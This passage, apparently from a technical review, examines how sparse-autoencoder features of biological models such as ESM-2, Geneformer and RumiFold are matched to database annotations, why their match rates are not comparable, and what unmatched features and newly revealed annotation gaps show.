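It would be easy to read these results as a ranking, with Geneformer's features the most meaningful at 52% and RumiFold's the least at 14%. The studies measured different things:

| Model | Compared with | Requirement for a match | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | 433 Swiss-Prot concepts | F1 above 0.5, twice | Under 20% of features | No matches with shuffled network weights |
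| ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | 476 Swiss-Prot concepts | F1 above 0.5 | 49% of concepts | The smaller ESM-2 model, at 15% to 20% |
| Geneformer | Gene sets from five databases | One significant overlap | 52.4% of features | None for the match rate |
| RumiFold | 9,276 concepts | Better than an untrained dictionary | 13.7% of features | 1.1% for an untrained dictionary |

The result can change severalfold depending only on whether it is a percentage of concepts or of features. In the larger ESM-2 model, 49% of the concepts had a matching feature, but at most 13% of the features had a label, because there were at most 2,677 matching pairs for 20,480 features.

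A Geneformer feature needed only one overlap unlikely to be due to chance, with any gene set in any of five databases, to count as matched. A very small overlap can be statistically significant even when the gene set describes the feature poorly. F1 instead measures how well the label fits, so many of Geneformer's matches might fail a comparable F1 test.

The baselines also test different things. Simon and Zou shuffled the network and trained the autoencoder as usual, which tests whether the labels depend on what the network learned. Lu and colleagues left the dictionary untrained to test whether the labels depend on training the autoencoder. Their labelling rule already uses an untrained dictionary as its standard, which partly guarantees that one will score low. Geneformer's 52.4% has no baseline of either kind. A Geneformer with random weights would still receive genes that rise and fall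 together, and its features might match a fair number of gene sets for that reason alone.

Even within one study, a higher percentage doesn't always mean a better catalogue. RumiFold gets its input from another protein model, and 21.3% of the features in that input had labels, compared with 13.7% in RumiFold's own record. But RumiFold's record had a dedicated feature for 19 of 69 kinds of active site, while the input had one for only 7. The extra labels in the input were mostly for protein families.

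### What else can produce a match

The choice of background, the list of genes from which the 20 could have come, can also produce matches to pathways of highly active genes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 4 of a feature's top 20 genes belong to a pathway of 100 genes. With a background of 20,000 genes, the chance of such an overlap is about 0.000003. If only 5,000 genes are active enough in these cells for the model to see them, and the whole pathway is among them, the chance is about 0.0006, or 200 times higher. With 1,000 pathways to test and no other match, the correction sets the limit at 0.00005, so the feature gets the label with the larger background but not with the smaller one. Any pathway of very active genes gets this advantage from the larger background.

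Well-studied genes have a similar advantage because they belong to more gene sets, so a feature for 20 well-known cancer genes has many chances to match one. A feature for 20 genes that nobody has studied can't match any, however closely those genes work together. A fairer test would compare each feature with random sets of 20 genes that are as active and as heavily annotated as the feature's own. Kendiukhov's match rate doesn't include this control, which is this report's suggestion for addressing both problems.

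Errors in the database pass into the features' labels. Swiss-Prot is a good choice in this respect, since the enzyme audit found almost no errors in most of its families. KEGG, one of the five sources for Geneformer's labels, did much worse in the same audit. A catalogue could limit the effect of these errors by recording the database release and, as in GO's With/From field, the records that support each match, though none of these studies proposes this.

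Even a correct annotation may add little independent evidence. Curators often annotate a domain because a statistical model detected its sequence pattern. If a feature then matches that annotation, two programs have found the same pattern in the same sequence, but this doesn't show what the protein does.

Features can also be used to annotate proteins. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues use features as signatures to predict what unstudied enzymes do, with labels that GPT-5 wrote. If a database accepted such predictions and researchers later matched new features against it, the database could appear to confirm an earlier mistake. There is no documented case of this, and using only labels with experimental evidence would prevent it.

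Matches can also fail on new data. Evo 2, a language model for DNA, has a feature that its developers matched to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on other genomes. In some it was active in the prophages and almost nowhere else, while in others it was active in the wrong places or gave a noisy signal throughout. "Prophage" is a reasonable label for the feature, but a user would need to know which genomes it holds for.

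The best check on the labels is experimental data that were not used in the matching. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* used laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. Proteins had lost more function in the laboratory when a mutation silenced a labelled feature at more positions. The features had not been fitted to these measurements, so the result suggests that the labels carry some information about function as well as sequence.

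### Features that match nothing

Most protein-model features and almost half of Geneformer's have no match in the databases. Some may be noise or arbitrary products of one training run, some may mix several concepts, and some may represent biology that the databases lack.

Gaps in the databases are part of the explanation. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main collection of short functional patterns in the proteins of animals, plants and fungi had only about 350 entries in 2025, because finding each one takes a lot of laboratory work. Missing annotations also lower the scores of features that do match. If a feature is active on 100 sites of one kind and Swiss-Prot has recorded only 60 of them, its measured precision is 0.6, although its true precision is 1. Lu and colleagues therefore treat their scores as lower bounds.

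Simon and Zou found three unmatched features that respond to parts of glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. The feature they examined most closely had no match because most of the proteins that activate it have only a text description of their function, with no binding site marked on the sequence.

They also had a language model describe 1,200 features, matched or not, from examples and Swiss-Prot records. The language model then used the descriptions to predict how strongly new proteins would activate each feature, with a median correlation of 0.72. How well a feature matched Swiss-Prot correlated only weakly (0.11) with how well its description predicted activation, so a missing match is poor evidence that a feature is meaningless. But the language model could also read each new protein's name, family and GO terms, which makes 0.72 hard to compare with scores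 for ordinary text.

The evidence for Geneformer is weaker. At least 95% of its unmatched features tend to be active together with matched ones, which might suggest that they take part in the same processes. But Kendiukhov points out that each layer has only 6 to 12 groups of features that are active together, and these groups include nearly all the features, so an unmatched feature would almost certainly share a group with matched ones. Only 2% to 3% of the unmatched features formed clusters of their own with similar genes.

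Reappearance rates could help separate these cases, because an unmatched feature that appears in nearly every training run is a better candidate for new biology than one that appears in only one. This is also an inference, drawn from the experiments on language models.

### Missing annotations that features revealed

When a feature is active where the database has no label, the feature may be wrong or the database may be incomplete. Simon and Zou looked at a feature that is active on one amino acid of the Nudix box, a short pattern in enzymes that break down certain nucleotide compounds. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the annotation in Swiss-Prot, and InterPro listed a Nudix motif for the remaining one. A second feature was active on a protein that Swiss-Prot did not label as having a peptidase domain, a region that cuts other proteins. InterPro had that label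 too.

These are real gaps in Swiss-Prot, and the features revealed them though no one was looking for them. But InterPro also relies on sequence patterns, so it confirms the pattern and not the function. Simon and Zou also used the glycosyltransferase feature to suggest binding sites in proteins with none recorded, and they say these suggestions still need testing.

Silberg and colleagues did the same on a larger scale. Their pipeline identified at least 491 missing annotations in CATH, a database that classifies proteins by shape. A similar shape is better evidence of shared function than a similar sequence pattern alone, but proteins with the same overall shape can have different functions.

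The closest thing to a laboratory confirmation comes from RumiFold, though it involved the model's attention, not an autoencoder feature. In 2023, biochemists showed that the human protein TMEM68 makes a type of fat and stops working if one histidine is changed. Lu and colleagues had excluded the protein and its relatives from the training on functional sites. When prompted for TMEM68's function, the model still placed 11% of its attention on that histidine, more than on any of the other 323 amino acids.

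However, the experiment came before the model, and Lu and colleagues say that a comparison with related enzymes would have suggested the same amino acid. They chose this protein as an example, and across 369 other enzymes, attention found known sites only about as well as a simple measure of how deeply each amino acid is buried. They also predict that another protein, DORIP1, cuts other proteins using a particular cysteine, but nobody has tested this. RumiFold's written answer supports the prediction, but a separate classifier built on the model gave the activity a low score.
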